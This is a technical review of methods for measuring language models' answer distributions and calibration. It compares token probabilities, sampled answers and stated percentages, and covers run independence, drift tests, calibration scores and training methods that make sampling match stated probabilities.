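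The search works well because memorised passages are unusually predictable. For a 50-token text to have a probability of 0.001, its tokens must have a geometric mean probability of 0.87, so the text rarely departs from the model's first choices. The wording of an ordinary opinion is less predictable. A model may say yes in 60% of runs but give thousands of different explanations, each with a tiny probability. A search that finds 800 of them could give a lower bound close to zero, which is correct but useless. The method also needs token probabilities.

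### When runs are not independent draws from one model

The standard errors above assume that every run is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that outsiders cannot verify this for a closed model, even if they start a new session for each run. Zhou and colleagues warn that caching or gradual changes to a service would violate their assumptions, and they could not detect either directly.

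Caching makes a sample less informative when a service stores complete replies and returns them again. If 100 replies consist of 20 independent replies repeated five times each, they contain as much information as 20 runs, and the standard error for a probability of 50% is 11 percentage points instead of 5. More generally, if every pair among $n$ runs has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the observed share is $1 + (n-1)\rho$ times the value from the usual formula. Storing only the processed prompt saves computing time and doesn't have this effect, because the service still draws each reply at random. Evaluators can look for stored replies by comparing complete texts. Long explanations that match exactly at temperature 1 suggest that the service is reusing replies, though identical one-word answers are normal.

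Rounding can also affect the results. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a sum. A server may change the order when it processes a request together with others. This hardly matters at temperature 1, because a tiny change in a token probability has little effect on the answer distribution. But at temperature 0 it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ completely. This may be one reason nearly half of the services in Parikh's census still gave varied answers at temperature 0. Repeated runs at that setting may partly measure server load, and their frequencies do not estimate the probabilities at temperature 1.

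A provider may also change a model without changing its name. An evaluator who collects half the runs before the change and half after it will report the average of two answer distributions. Recording the time of each run makes such a change visible. Zhou and colleagues sent the five runs of each problem to the provider in one batch, so the run labels did not show the order in which the service processed them.

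Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose detecting change by keeping an early distribution as a reference and measuring the distance between it and later distributions. Two batches from an unchanged model also differ by chance, so the evaluator can use a permutation test to check whether the observed distance is unusually large. The evaluator combines the two batches, splits them at random into groups of the original sizes, and calculates the distance between the groups. After several thousand splits, the p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the observed one. The test works for any number of options and any measure of distance, but the runs within each batch must be independent.

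Small changes take many runs to detect. For an answer with a probability near 50%, a test at the 5% level needs about 390 runs in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 10 points, and about 100 runs per batch for a shift of 20 points. An evaluator who tests 100 prompts every week at this level should also expect about five false alarms a week, though a stricter threshold would reduce that number. In a comparison of two prompts rather than two dates, alternating between the prompts throughout the experiment helps prevent a change in the model from being mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

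## Comparing token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages

The World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, includes the question "How important is family in your life?" with four options, from A (very important) to D (not at all important). An evaluator can put this question to a language model and read the token probabilities of the four letters, run the prompt many times and count the answers, or ask the model to write a percentage for each option. The results can differ, even in which option ranks first. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) illustrates the output formats with letter probabilities of 0.21, 0.65, 0.10 and 0.04, where B is highest, and stated percentages of 40, 35, 15 and 10, where A is highest.

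Repeated sampling follows the definition of an answer distribution most closely, and its only errors are sampling error and parser mistakes. Sampled answers can therefore be used to check token probabilities and stated percentages.

### Reading the option letters

The letter method comes from multiple-choice knowledge tests. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues applied it to 1,498 opinion questions from American polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Their prompt shows the question and its lettered options and ends where the answer should begin. They take the model's next-token probability for each option letter except the one for "Refused" and divide it by the sum of those probabilities. They report the share for "Refused" separately.

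Commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens, so an answer's letter may be missing. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned up to 100 tokens and AI21 Labs' returned up to 10. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing letter the largest probability it could have, which is either the probability of the least likely token returned or the total probability left for unreturned tokens, whichever is smaller.

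Suppose an interface returns the five most likely tokens: "A" with probability 0.50, "B" with 0.20, "The" with 0.15, "C" with 0.05 and "I" with 0.04. The remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.06, but "D" can have at most 0.04 because it is no more likely than the last token on the list. Rescaling the four letters to sum to 1 gives D a share between zero and 5.1%, and A a share between 67% and 63%, as the probability of "D" goes from zero to 0.04. If two letters are missing, they may not both be able to reach the maximum at once, because together they can't exceed the remaining probability. The evaluator therefore has to work out the range for each letter separately.

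With 20 returned tokens and four options, this uncertainty is usually small. A missing letter is no more likely than any of the 20 tokens, so its probability is at most 1/21, and normally far less.

A larger problem is that rescaling can hide how much probability falls on tokens that are not option letters. In the example, that share is at least 21%, and replies that begin with "The" or "I" may go on to give any answer or none. Santurkar and colleagues measured how much probability their nine models put on the letters. It was high for models trained on human feedback, but for some models it averaged only about 30%. If "A" has probability 0.18, "B" has 0.12 and other tokens have 0.70, rescaling gives A 60%. Even if every reply that starts with a letter means that option, the true share of A could be anywhere from 18% to 88%.

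### When the first token and the written answer disagree

*My Answer is C* measured how often the letter method picks a different answer from the one the model writes. It tested six chat models from 2023 on 414 of the opinion questions, presenting each question ten times with its options in different orders. The researchers recorded the most likely option letter at the first token, then let the model write a full reply at temperature 0. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies assigned each reply to an option or to refusal, and was right for 99% of the test replies.

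The two answers differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain some of these mismatches, but a considerable share were unrelated to refusals. The smallest model refused about half the questions, typically in a sentence starting with a word such as "I", which the letter method ignores.

Asking for an answer that starts with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most models, but including a sample question with "Answer: C" often increased it. With that sample, the letter method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% when the prompt asked for a single letter and gave no sample. The written answers were spread more evenly.

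On a standard knowledge test, the first-token answer differed from the written answer on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral, a larger Mistral model, and on 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Mixtral's accuracy was still almost the same under both methods, at 66.3% for written answers and 65.9% for first tokens. First-token probabilities can therefore give an accurate average over many questions even when they misreport the model's answers to some of them.

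For five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token choices when the options were reordered. This comparison is partly unfair for the smallest Llama 2, because a model that refuses a question in every order counts as perfectly consistent.

These rates come from old models and compare only the top answer under each method, not whole distributions. Larger models did better, and current models may follow formatting instructions more reliably still, but the underlying problem remains. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) adjusted models so that their answers would match the proportions in which people gave each answer. When they trained only the first-token probabilities to match, the models often failed to complete the answers.

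### Checking whether the model would finish the answer

For an answer of several tokens, the probability of the first token is only an upper bound on the probability of the whole answer. Qiu and colleagues correct for this without sampling. Given $K$ answers that people have provided, they look at the model's $K$ most likely first tokens. If one of these tokens begins a human answer, they feed the model the complete answer and check whether each further token is the one the model ranks highest at that point. This is equivalent to starting the model with the first token and seeing whether it writes exactly that answer at temperature 0. The estimate is

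$$\hat p(y_k \mid x) = p(t_{k,1} \mid x)\, c_k(x),$$

where $t_{k,1}$ is the first token of answer $y_k$, and $c_k$ is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. All remaining probability goes into a category called "other". Unlike rescaling, this shows how often the model would say something not on the list.

The correction is crude because the check is all or nothing. Suppose the question is which country to visit, and the first token is "New" with probability 0.30. If "Zealand" follows with probability 0.70, "New Zealand" passes and keeps the full 0.30 instead of its true probability of 0.21. If "Zealand" follows with probability 0.45 and "Caledonia" with 0.55, "New Zealand" fails and gets zero instead of 0.135. The method also merges answers that share a first token, such as "red car" and "red bus".

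An evaluator with the model's weights can calculate the exact probability of an answer string without another pass through the model. The pass that checks the further tokens also gives their probabilities, which the evaluator can multiply by the first token's probability. Neither method counts other wordings of the same answer, such as "I'd go to New Zealand".

### Asking for percentages

To get a stated distribution, the evaluator asks the model for a percentage for each option, in a fixed format, and rescales the numbers if they don't add up to 100. A single run can cover every option, and the method works with any model that follows instructions.

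Asking a model to state percentages became popular after Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared three readouts in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025): letter probabilities, stated percentages, and a written sequence of simulated answers. According to the summary in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), stated percentages came closest to the answers of human groups. Letter probabilities did worse, largely because they tended to put almost all the probability on one or two options. This supports using stated percentages to forecast what people will say, but it doesn't show that they describe how often the model itself gives each answer.

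A written sequence of simulated answers has a similar limitation. When a model writes "A, B, B, A" in one reply, each letter depends on the letters before it, so the sequence is one run, not four independent ones.

Stated percentages also vary from run to run. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked models for the probabilities that a traveller would fly to each of 300 American airports. At a temperature of 0.2, two distributions from the same model and prompt had identical top fives in 36 of 74 comparisons. For trips from Indianapolis, the first reply gave 19 destinations a positive probability, and 20 replies together covered 32. Less likely destinations varied most. Averaging several replies makes the result steadier, but it can't remove an error they all share.

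Different models also stated very different percentages. For 20 traveller profiles, the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama put the same destination first only 30% of the time. The researchers did not compare the percentages with real travel data, so their results don't show which model was more accurate.

### Models whose letters and percentages disagree

*Speak vs. Know* compares letter probabilities and stated percentages directly. The researchers gave three open models questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They told the model to answer as a typical respondent from a particular country in one condition, and named no country in the other. They took the letter probabilities from the first token and generated the percentages at temperature 0. The table shows how often the two readouts had the same top answer, and the entropy of each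 when the prompt named no country. Entropy here measures how spread out the probability is, from 0 when one option has all of it to 1 when all options are equally likely.

| Model | Same top answer, no country | Same top answer, country named | Entropy of letters | Entropy of percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.1% | 64.9% | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.1% | 62.5% | 0.51 | 0.83 |
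| OLMo-3.1-32B | 56.2% | 60.5% | 0.42 | 0.87 |

When a country was named, the stated percentages and the letter probabilities gave different top answers on 37% of questions on average. Human answers had an average entropy of 0.77, so the percentages were slightly too even and the letter probabilities were far too concentrated. The top answers from both readouts were about equally close to the most common human answer, so the percentages matched people better because of their spread, not because their top answers were better.

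Two readouts can have different top answers without differing much overall. In the family example, A leads B by only five points in the stated percentages, so a small change would reverse their order. The total variation distance between the readouts, 0.30 in that example, is more informative than whether the top answers match.

Liu and colleagues then combined the two distributions. If $D_{\text{letters}}$ and $D_{\text{stated}}$ are the two readouts, the combined distribution is

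$$D = w\,D_{\text{letters}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}.$$

Each model and dataset has a single weight $w$, chosen to minimise the sum of the total variation distance from the stated percentages and a penalty that applies when the letters' top answer does not come first in the combination.

A small weight is often enough. Suppose the letters put option $t$ ahead of option $k$ by $g$, while the percentages put $k$ ahead of $t$ by $d$. In the combination, $t$ leads by $wg - (1-w)d$, which is positive when

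$$w > \frac{d}{g+d}.$$

In the family example, B leads A by 0.44 in the letters and trails by 0.05 in the stated percentages. B therefore comes first in a weighted average if the weight $w$ on the letters is above 0.05/0.49, or about 10%. The average's distance from the stated percentages is $w$ times the distance between the two readouts, or about 0.03 when $w$ is 10%.

The researchers tested the method on six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and on three sets of opinion data: contentious American poll questions, ratings of books, and questions on which countries disagree. On average, the stated percentages had the same top answer as the letters in 71.6% of cases, and the combination did in 95.6%. However, the average total variation distance from human answers rose by 17%, from 0.288 to 0.338, though the paper calls this increase slight.

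The paper's overall score subtracts this distance from the rate of matching top answers, so a percentage point of either counts equally. For Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1, the combination beat the better single readout by 0.14 to 0.25 on this score. With a distance that penalises near misses on an ordered scale less than wide ones, the average advantage shrank to between 0.006 and 0.080, depending on the model. The letters also get a perfect matching rate by definition, because the score measures agreement with them.

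An evaluator who only wants the letters' top answer to come first doesn't need to fit one weight for a whole dataset. The inequality gives the smallest weight that achieves this for each question, and using it would make the top answers agree on every question. But neither a single weight nor per-question weights produce an estimate of an answer distribution. If B gets 65% from the letters and 35% from the stated percentages, a mixture in between is not the frequency of B under either prompt.

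### Do token probabilities show what the model does?

*Speak vs. Know* calls the letter probabilities the model's behaviour and the stated percentages its knowledge. It argues that a model outputs the letter with the highest probability, so if the stated percentages rank a different answer first, that answer is "one the model never outputs". This is true only when the software always picks the most likely token.

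The model in the family example would answer A in 21% of runs at temperature 1 and in about 9% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it would always answer B, even though the letter probabilities give B 65%. The full set of letter probabilities describes behaviour at temperature 1, whereas the claim about answers that never appear holds only at temperature 0, which some services don't allow.

The claim also depends on the format. Both prompts in the study forbid any text beyond the answer, and the letter prompt allows only one character. In that setting, the letter probabilities give the exact answer distribution at temperature 1, as long as nearly all the probability is on the letters. They may be of little use for predicting what the same model writes in an ordinary conversation, where it can explain, qualify or decline.

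The letter probabilities also leave out any reasoning. A model that answers B immediately might usually choose A after working through the question. The study shows that two short-answer prompts often lead to different top answers, but it does not establish how the models behave in general use.

Stated percentages are also behaviour, since the model writes them in reply to a prompt. Calling them knowledge is an interpretation that would need its own test, such as checking whether they are accurate for groups whose answers the researchers have measured.

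### One destination or thirty-five

Huang and colleagues found a much larger gap in a pilot test. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to name one destination for a trip from Indianapolis, 300 times at each of two temperatures, and compared the answers with stated probabilities for the 300 airports.

| Temperature | Readout | Destinations | Entropy (bits) | Share of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 single choices | 1 | 0.00 | 100% |
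| 0.2 | 20 stated distributions | 35 | 3.97 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 300 single choices | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |
| 1.0 | 18 stated distributions | 34 | 4.25 | 46% |

At the lower temperature, every single choice was Chicago O'Hare. At the higher one, O'Hare received 97% and Chicago's other airport, Midway, the remaining 3%. (The paper credits a single reply with 35 destinations, but its table counts the destinations across all 20 replies.)

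The paper gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two readouts, on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.64 at the lower temperature. Because all the single choices were O'Hare, this value depends only on O'Hare's stated share $s$:

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac12\left[\,2 - (1+s)\log_2(1+s) + s\log_2 s\,\right].$$

A divergence of 0.64 corresponds to a stated share of about 18%, so the total variation distance is about 0.82. An evaluator who used the stated percentages to predict the model's single choices would expect some other airport in roughly four runs out of five, but the model never chose one.

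Huang and colleagues conclude that single choices fail to capture the structure of the distribution, and they use stated percentages for the rest of their study. But the 300 runs are a good estimate of the answer distribution for the single-choice prompt, where nearly all the probability is on O'Hare. They are a poor estimate only of where travellers go. The test covers one model and one departure city, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

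### Two prompts, two questions

O'Hare could be the best single guess for every traveller even if only 18% of travellers go there. A model that always names O'Hare but gives it a probability of 18% would be making the best guess and giving the correct probability. The same reasoning applies to Wagner and Abend's biased coin.

The prompts in *Speak vs. Know* differ in a similar way. The letter prompt asks the model to simulate one answer, while the percentage prompt asks for a distribution based on "your understanding of how humans may respond", even when it names no country. So the difference in spread between the two readouts is not evidence that they contradict each other.

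The different top answers are harder to explain this way, because the best guess for one respondent should usually be the most common answer. But "typical" is ambiguous. Suppose that on a scale from A to D, 40% of a country chooses A, 15% B, 10% C and 35% D. The most common answer is A, but the median respondent chooses B, so a model could reasonably treat either as typical. Small leads and a preference for particular positions in the list could also add to the disagreement. The study does not separate these causes from a real conflict between what the model states about a group and how it answers as a member of that group.

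The comparison would be fairer if both prompts were about the same quantity. To compare forecasts about people, the evaluator could ask the model to pick one traveller at random and name that traveller's destination, then compare the frequencies over many runs with the stated percentages. A gap would then count against the model, since correct random draws should follow its stated distribution.

To study the model's own choices, an evaluator could show it the single-choice prompt and ask how often it would give each answer in 100 fresh runs. The evaluator can then check the stated percentages against sampled answers. Neither study included this question, so the gaps they report do not show how well a model can predict its own answers.

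### Models that reason first or hide their token probabilities

The available readouts depend on how the evaluator can use the model.

| Access | Token probabilities | Sampled answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights, immediate answer | Exact for any listed string | Yes | Yes |
| Public weights, reasoning first | Only after each sampled reasoning text, then averaged | Yes | Yes |
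| Interface returning a few top tokens | Often enough for option letters, not for long lists | Yes | Yes |
| Interface returning no token probabilities | No | Yes | Yes |

A few top tokens are not enough when the list of possible answers is long. In the airport study, a short list of top tokens at the first step would cover only a fraction of the 300 airports. An airport code can take several tokens, so Huang and colleagues estimate that finding the probabilities of all 300 would require 300 to 900 passes through the model.

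An interface may change token probabilities before returning them. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned a probability of 1 for a single token when they set the temperature to 0, so they had to use temperature 1 to see the original values. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did not require this. An evaluator can detect this problem by requesting token probabilities for the same prompt at two temperatures and checking whether they differ.

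When researchers can't access a model's token probabilities, they often use stated percentages instead. The 2025 study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, which covers GPT-5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, cites this lack of access and the poor calibration of token probabilities as reasons for using stated percentages. But sampling doesn't require token probabilities either, and for a reasoning model behind a restricted interface, it is the only one of the three methods that directly estimates the model's answer distribution.

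The obstacle is the number of runs. That study uses 144 survey questions, so running each one 100 times takes 14,400 runs, which is manageable for many evaluators. Repeating this for personas from 66 countries takes 950,400 runs, while asking once for percentages in each case takes 9,504. An evaluator who can't do full sampling can still run a random subset of the questions 100 times each and measure how far the stated percentages are from the sampled frequencies. If the gap is large, the percentages may still be useful forecasts of human opinion, but they can't be used in place of the model's own answers.

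## Testing output probabilities against known frequencies

A probability can accurately describe how often a language model gives an answer and still be a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" in 90% of runs when asked for the capital of Australia. Then 90% is the right probability for "Sydney" in the model's answer distribution, but it is far too high as the chance that the answer is correct, because the capital is Canberra.

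Calibration means agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies, so a test of calibration has to specify which frequency. Researchers use three:

| Target | An 80% probability is calibrated if |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 80% of the answers with that confidence are right |
| A chance process in the prompt | the prompt implies that the outcome happens 80% of the time |
| The model's own answers | the model gives that answer in 80% of fresh runs |

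An evaluator needs many questions to test probabilities against correctness, because a single answer is either right or wrong. One prompt is enough to test them against the other two targets. A probability can also be accurate for one target but not another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B stated 18% for Chicago O'Hare, which may be right about travellers but is far from how often the model itself chose that airport.

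### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose a model answers ten questions and attaches a confidence to each answer.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Expected calibration error sorts $n$ answers into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr| = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15.$$

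The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is

$$\frac{4(0.1)^2 + 1(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 3(0.6)^2}{10} = 0.225.$$

Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers, each with 60% confidence. Six of the ten are correct, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. The first model is overconfident, but its confidence gives some information about which answers are correct.

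The Brier score combines both qualities. Poor calibration contributes 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025 to the first model's score of 0.225. Changing its confidences to 80% and 40% would lower the score to 0.200, which reflects uncertainty about which answers within each group are right.

Ten answers are far too few to test calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that used 90% and 60% five times each would have an expected calibration error of about 0.14 on average, just by chance. The error can also fall without the model's confidence becoming more informative. If a model is always 95% confident and its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, its calibration error falls from 0.35 to 0.15. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns about this effect during training, and also reports a version of the measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

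### Calibration before and after training for correct answers

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the probabilities large models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct, provided the questions were suitably formatted. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The curve was close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, before post-training and clearly further from it afterwards.

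Studies of finished models disagree. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Wei and colleagues that found good calibration in GPT models and another by Phan and colleagues that found poor calibration. The second study introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a deliberately difficult set of questions, and a model that is confident on every question will appear worst calibrated on those it most often gets wrong.

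The training of reasoning models is another source of overconfidence. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, which has the model produce answers and raises the probability of those that earn a reward. For mathematics and code, the reward often depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) cites three earlier studies for the claim that models trained this way are systematically overconfident. Rewarding only correctness gives a model no reason to express doubt, since a wrong answer earns nothing whether it is hesitant or confident.

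One remedy is to have the model state a confidence $c$ and subtract a Brier penalty from its reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is $(c - C)^2$, where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is therefore $c = p$, and at that confidence the expected score still rises with the chance of being right. Scores are called proper scoring rules when reporting the true probability gives the best expected result. Damani and colleagues (2025) used a Brier penalty in a method called RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

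Rewarding calibration during training does not guarantee calibration on new questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the average confidence of models trained with standard RLCR exceeded their accuracy by 23.0 percentage points on MinervaMath, a hard mathematics test. The gap was 29.1 points on a general reasoning test and 52.4 points on NQOpen, a set of factual questions, both outside the training domain. On an easier mathematics test, the models were underconfident. The paper adds a stage of supervised training on confidence before the reinforcement learning, which reduced both the overconfidence and the underconfidence.

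Calibration can also change while a model reasons. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared models after three kinds of training. After reinforcement learning, confidence best separated correct from incorrect reasoning once the reasoning ended, so selecting the confident runs improved the combined answer. After distillation, in which another model guides the training, confidence was fairly informative before reasoning began, but selecting confident runs at the end made the combined answer worse. It is therefore hard to interpret a single calibration figure for a reasoning model without knowing when confidence was measured.

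### Confidence in one response or in the whole question

A model that gives different answers in different runs has a success rate on each question. Yang and colleagues distinguish this rate from the correctness of any one response. In terms of the answer distribution, the success rate is the total probability of the correct answers:

$$\mu(x) = \sum_{a \text{ correct}} \pi(a \mid x).$$

Response calibration compares a confidence with the correctness of one sampled response, while capability calibration compares it with $\mu(x)$, the probability that a sampled response to $x$ is correct. If a model solves a problem in 70% of runs, the ideal capability confidence is 70%. Someone who could check a particular response perfectly would have 100% confidence in it if it were right and 0% if it were wrong.

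Perfect capability calibration requires a model's confidence on each question to match its success rate on that question. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. A model that was 60% confident about everything would fail if it solved some questions every time and others never, even if 60% of its answers were correct overall.

The Brier scores for the two targets have a simple relationship. If $s$ is a confidence fixed before the response, then averaging over responses to one question gives

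$$E\left[(s-C)^2\right] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

The last term is the variance of the response's correctness. A confidence of 70% on a problem with a 70% success rate has an expected response score of 0.21 and a capability score of zero. The variance does not depend on $s$, so on average both scores give the same ranking of methods that use only the question. The distinction matters more for methods that assess a particular response, or for measuring how much of the error comes from the confidence estimate.

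The variance differs between tests. Yang and colleagues include a baseline that picks a confidence at random between 0 and 1, and its expected capability score equals one third minus the average variance. Their results for Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, imply an average variance of about 0.12 on GPQA, a hard science test, and 0.02 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Their best method scored 0.107 on GPQA. Scoring the same estimates against single responses would have given about 0.228, more than half of it due to the randomness of the model's answers.

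Yang and colleagues tested the practical difference by predicting the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct, which is $1-(1-\mu)^k$ for a success rate of $\mu$. A model that solves a problem in 30% of runs has a 99.7% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Someone who estimated a success rate of zero from one wrong response would predict that the model never succeeds.

They compared such predictions with those of a probe, a simple formula that estimates the success rate from a model's internal activations before the model writes anything. The table shows the mean squared error for Qwen3-8B on 500 competition mathematics problems.

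| Basis of prediction | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known correctness of one response | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| Probe | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.013 |

An imperfect estimate of the success rate was more useful than knowing for certain whether one response was right, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the error at 64 attempts was 0.003 using the estimate and 0.044 using the single response.

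The researchers then compared ways of estimating success rates for three open models on seven tests. The probe was generally best for Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, while gpt-oss-20b did well when it stated the probability that it would solve the question. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence scored 0.467 on SimpleQA, worse than the 0.311 for random guesses.

Qwen's score fell to 0.027 after a correction fitted to other questions with known success rates. The correction maps each stated confidence to an observed success rate while keeping the confidences in the same order. The low score does not establish that the corrected confidence predicts which questions the model will solve, because on a test where a model rarely succeeds, giving every question the same low confidence would also score well.

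### Marbles in a bag

When a prompt describes a chance process, the evaluator can calculate the exact probabilities. Lovering and colleagues gave twelve models sentences that stated how many marbles of each colour were in a bag and described a person reaching in blindly. The models had to supply the colour of the marble drawn. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the probability of red should be just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave red 99.7%.

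The full test had 165,000 marble problems, with different numbers, colours and wordings. The paper's distance measure equals the total variation distance multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$ when there are two options and a model puts all its probability on them, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost did. Converted to total variation distance, some of the averages are:

| Forecast | Average distance from the right probabilities |
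|---|---|
| Always 70% for the more numerous colour | 0.11 |
| Random split, never more uneven than about 73 to 27 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 |
| Always 100% for the more numerous colour | 0.33 |

No model beat the 70% rule on the marble problems or on word problems, such as predicting which tree lightning will strike. On the word problems, all twelve models also did worse than the rule that assigns 100% to the outcome with the larger number.

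GPT-4o mini tended to choose the more numerous colour when white came first in the sentence, but when white came second, it tended to choose the first colour, even when that was the less numerous one. A test that used only one colour pair in one order could have been very misleading about the model.

Base models assigned only 30% to 54% of their probability to the listed colours. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, greatly increased that share in most models, but it also reduced the entropy of the answers, by an average of 0.50 bits on the marble problems, and left it too low. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test measured next-token probabilities without any reasoning, so the results may be a poor guide to current models that work out the fractions before answering.

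### Predicting an outcome or reproducing its odds

Wagner and Abend argue that many calibration studies confuse two goals. Distribution estimation means reproducing the frequency of each outcome. Response prediction means giving the answer most likely to be right. If their biased coin lands heads with probability $p > 0.5$, always predicting heads is right with probability $p$. Saying heads with probability $p$ is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The cost of matching the coin is therefore

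$$p - \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] = (1-p)(2p-1).$$

If a coin lands heads with probability $p = 0.7$, a model that always answers heads is right 70% of the time, and a model that answers heads at random 70% of the time is right 58% of the time. A model therefore can't both maximize its accuracy and match the coin's frequencies.

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, whereas later training rewards good responses. Wagner and Abend conclude that a model which is 60% sure of an answer, and has no better one, should give that answer every time. Its answer probability would then be 100%, and anyone who treated this number as confidence would call the model overconfident. Their argument would explain the finding that instruction tuning harms calibration.

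This is a good reason not to read answer probabilities as statements of confidence, but it does not explain errors when a model is explicitly asked for its confidence. A model trained to report its chance of being right has failed at that task when it overstates the chance by 52 points.

GPT-4o's 99.7% for red looks like response prediction, because one extra red marble makes red the better guess. But Wagner and Abend also consider text in which a speaker faithfully reports an outcome they have seen, where the probabilities of the words should match those of the events. A story about someone who has already drawn a marble fits that case better. Lovering and colleagues also prompted the instruction-tuned models to match the numbers. Prediction may explain GPT-4o's answer, but it does not make 99.7% correct for that prompt.

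Arabi and colleagues described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. This coin gives a cleaner test because estimation and prediction require almost the same behaviour. The model should answer heads with probability 0.5% for estimation and zero for prediction, but its probability was 67.8%. Used as predictions, its answers would match the coin about 32% of the time, compared with 99.5% for always answering tails and 99.0% for answering heads with probability 0.5%. Confusing the two goals therefore cannot explain the error for this model and prompt.

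### Training a model to sample what it states

Arabi and colleagues then trained the same model to sample from distributions given in the prompt. They started with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, scores each one, and subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

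Giving every response in a group the same score, based on how well the whole group matches the target, fails because each score equals the group average, and subtracting that average leaves zero. Comparing several groups with each other avoids the zeros, but in the experiments it did not reduce the typical error on most of the training distributions.

Their solution, the witness advantage, scores each response according to whether its outcome is too common or too rare in the rest of the group. If $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of response $i$'s outcome and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other responses with that outcome, the score is

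$$A_i = 2\left(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right).$$

Suppose the target is 70% heads and a group of 64 responses contains 50 heads. For each heads response, 49 of the other 63 are heads, so it scores 2(0.70 − 0.778), or about −0.16. For each tails response, 13 of the other 63 are tails, so it scores about +0.19. Training therefore makes tails more likely. Before the group average is subtracted, the expected update reduces $\sum_x (\pi(x) - q(x))^2$, the squared distance between the model's answer distribution and the target. Subtracting the average adds a slight push towards fewer outcomes, which moves the ideal solution by at most 0.016 in total variation distance for groups of 64.

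The size of the score matters for rare outcomes. If training used only the score's sign, an outcome with a target probability of 0.1% would keep a positive expected score until its probability reached about 1.1%. On targets with many rare outcomes, the sign-only version ended with a median distance of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full method.

The researchers subtract the distance expected from sampling error alone and call the rest excess distance. On most of the training distributions, the median excess distance fell from 0.477 to 0.101. For new parameters in familiar families, it fell from 0.483 to 0.161. The next table gives results for five families that the model had not seen in training and for two tests of general ability.

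| Method | Excess distance | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Instruction test (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

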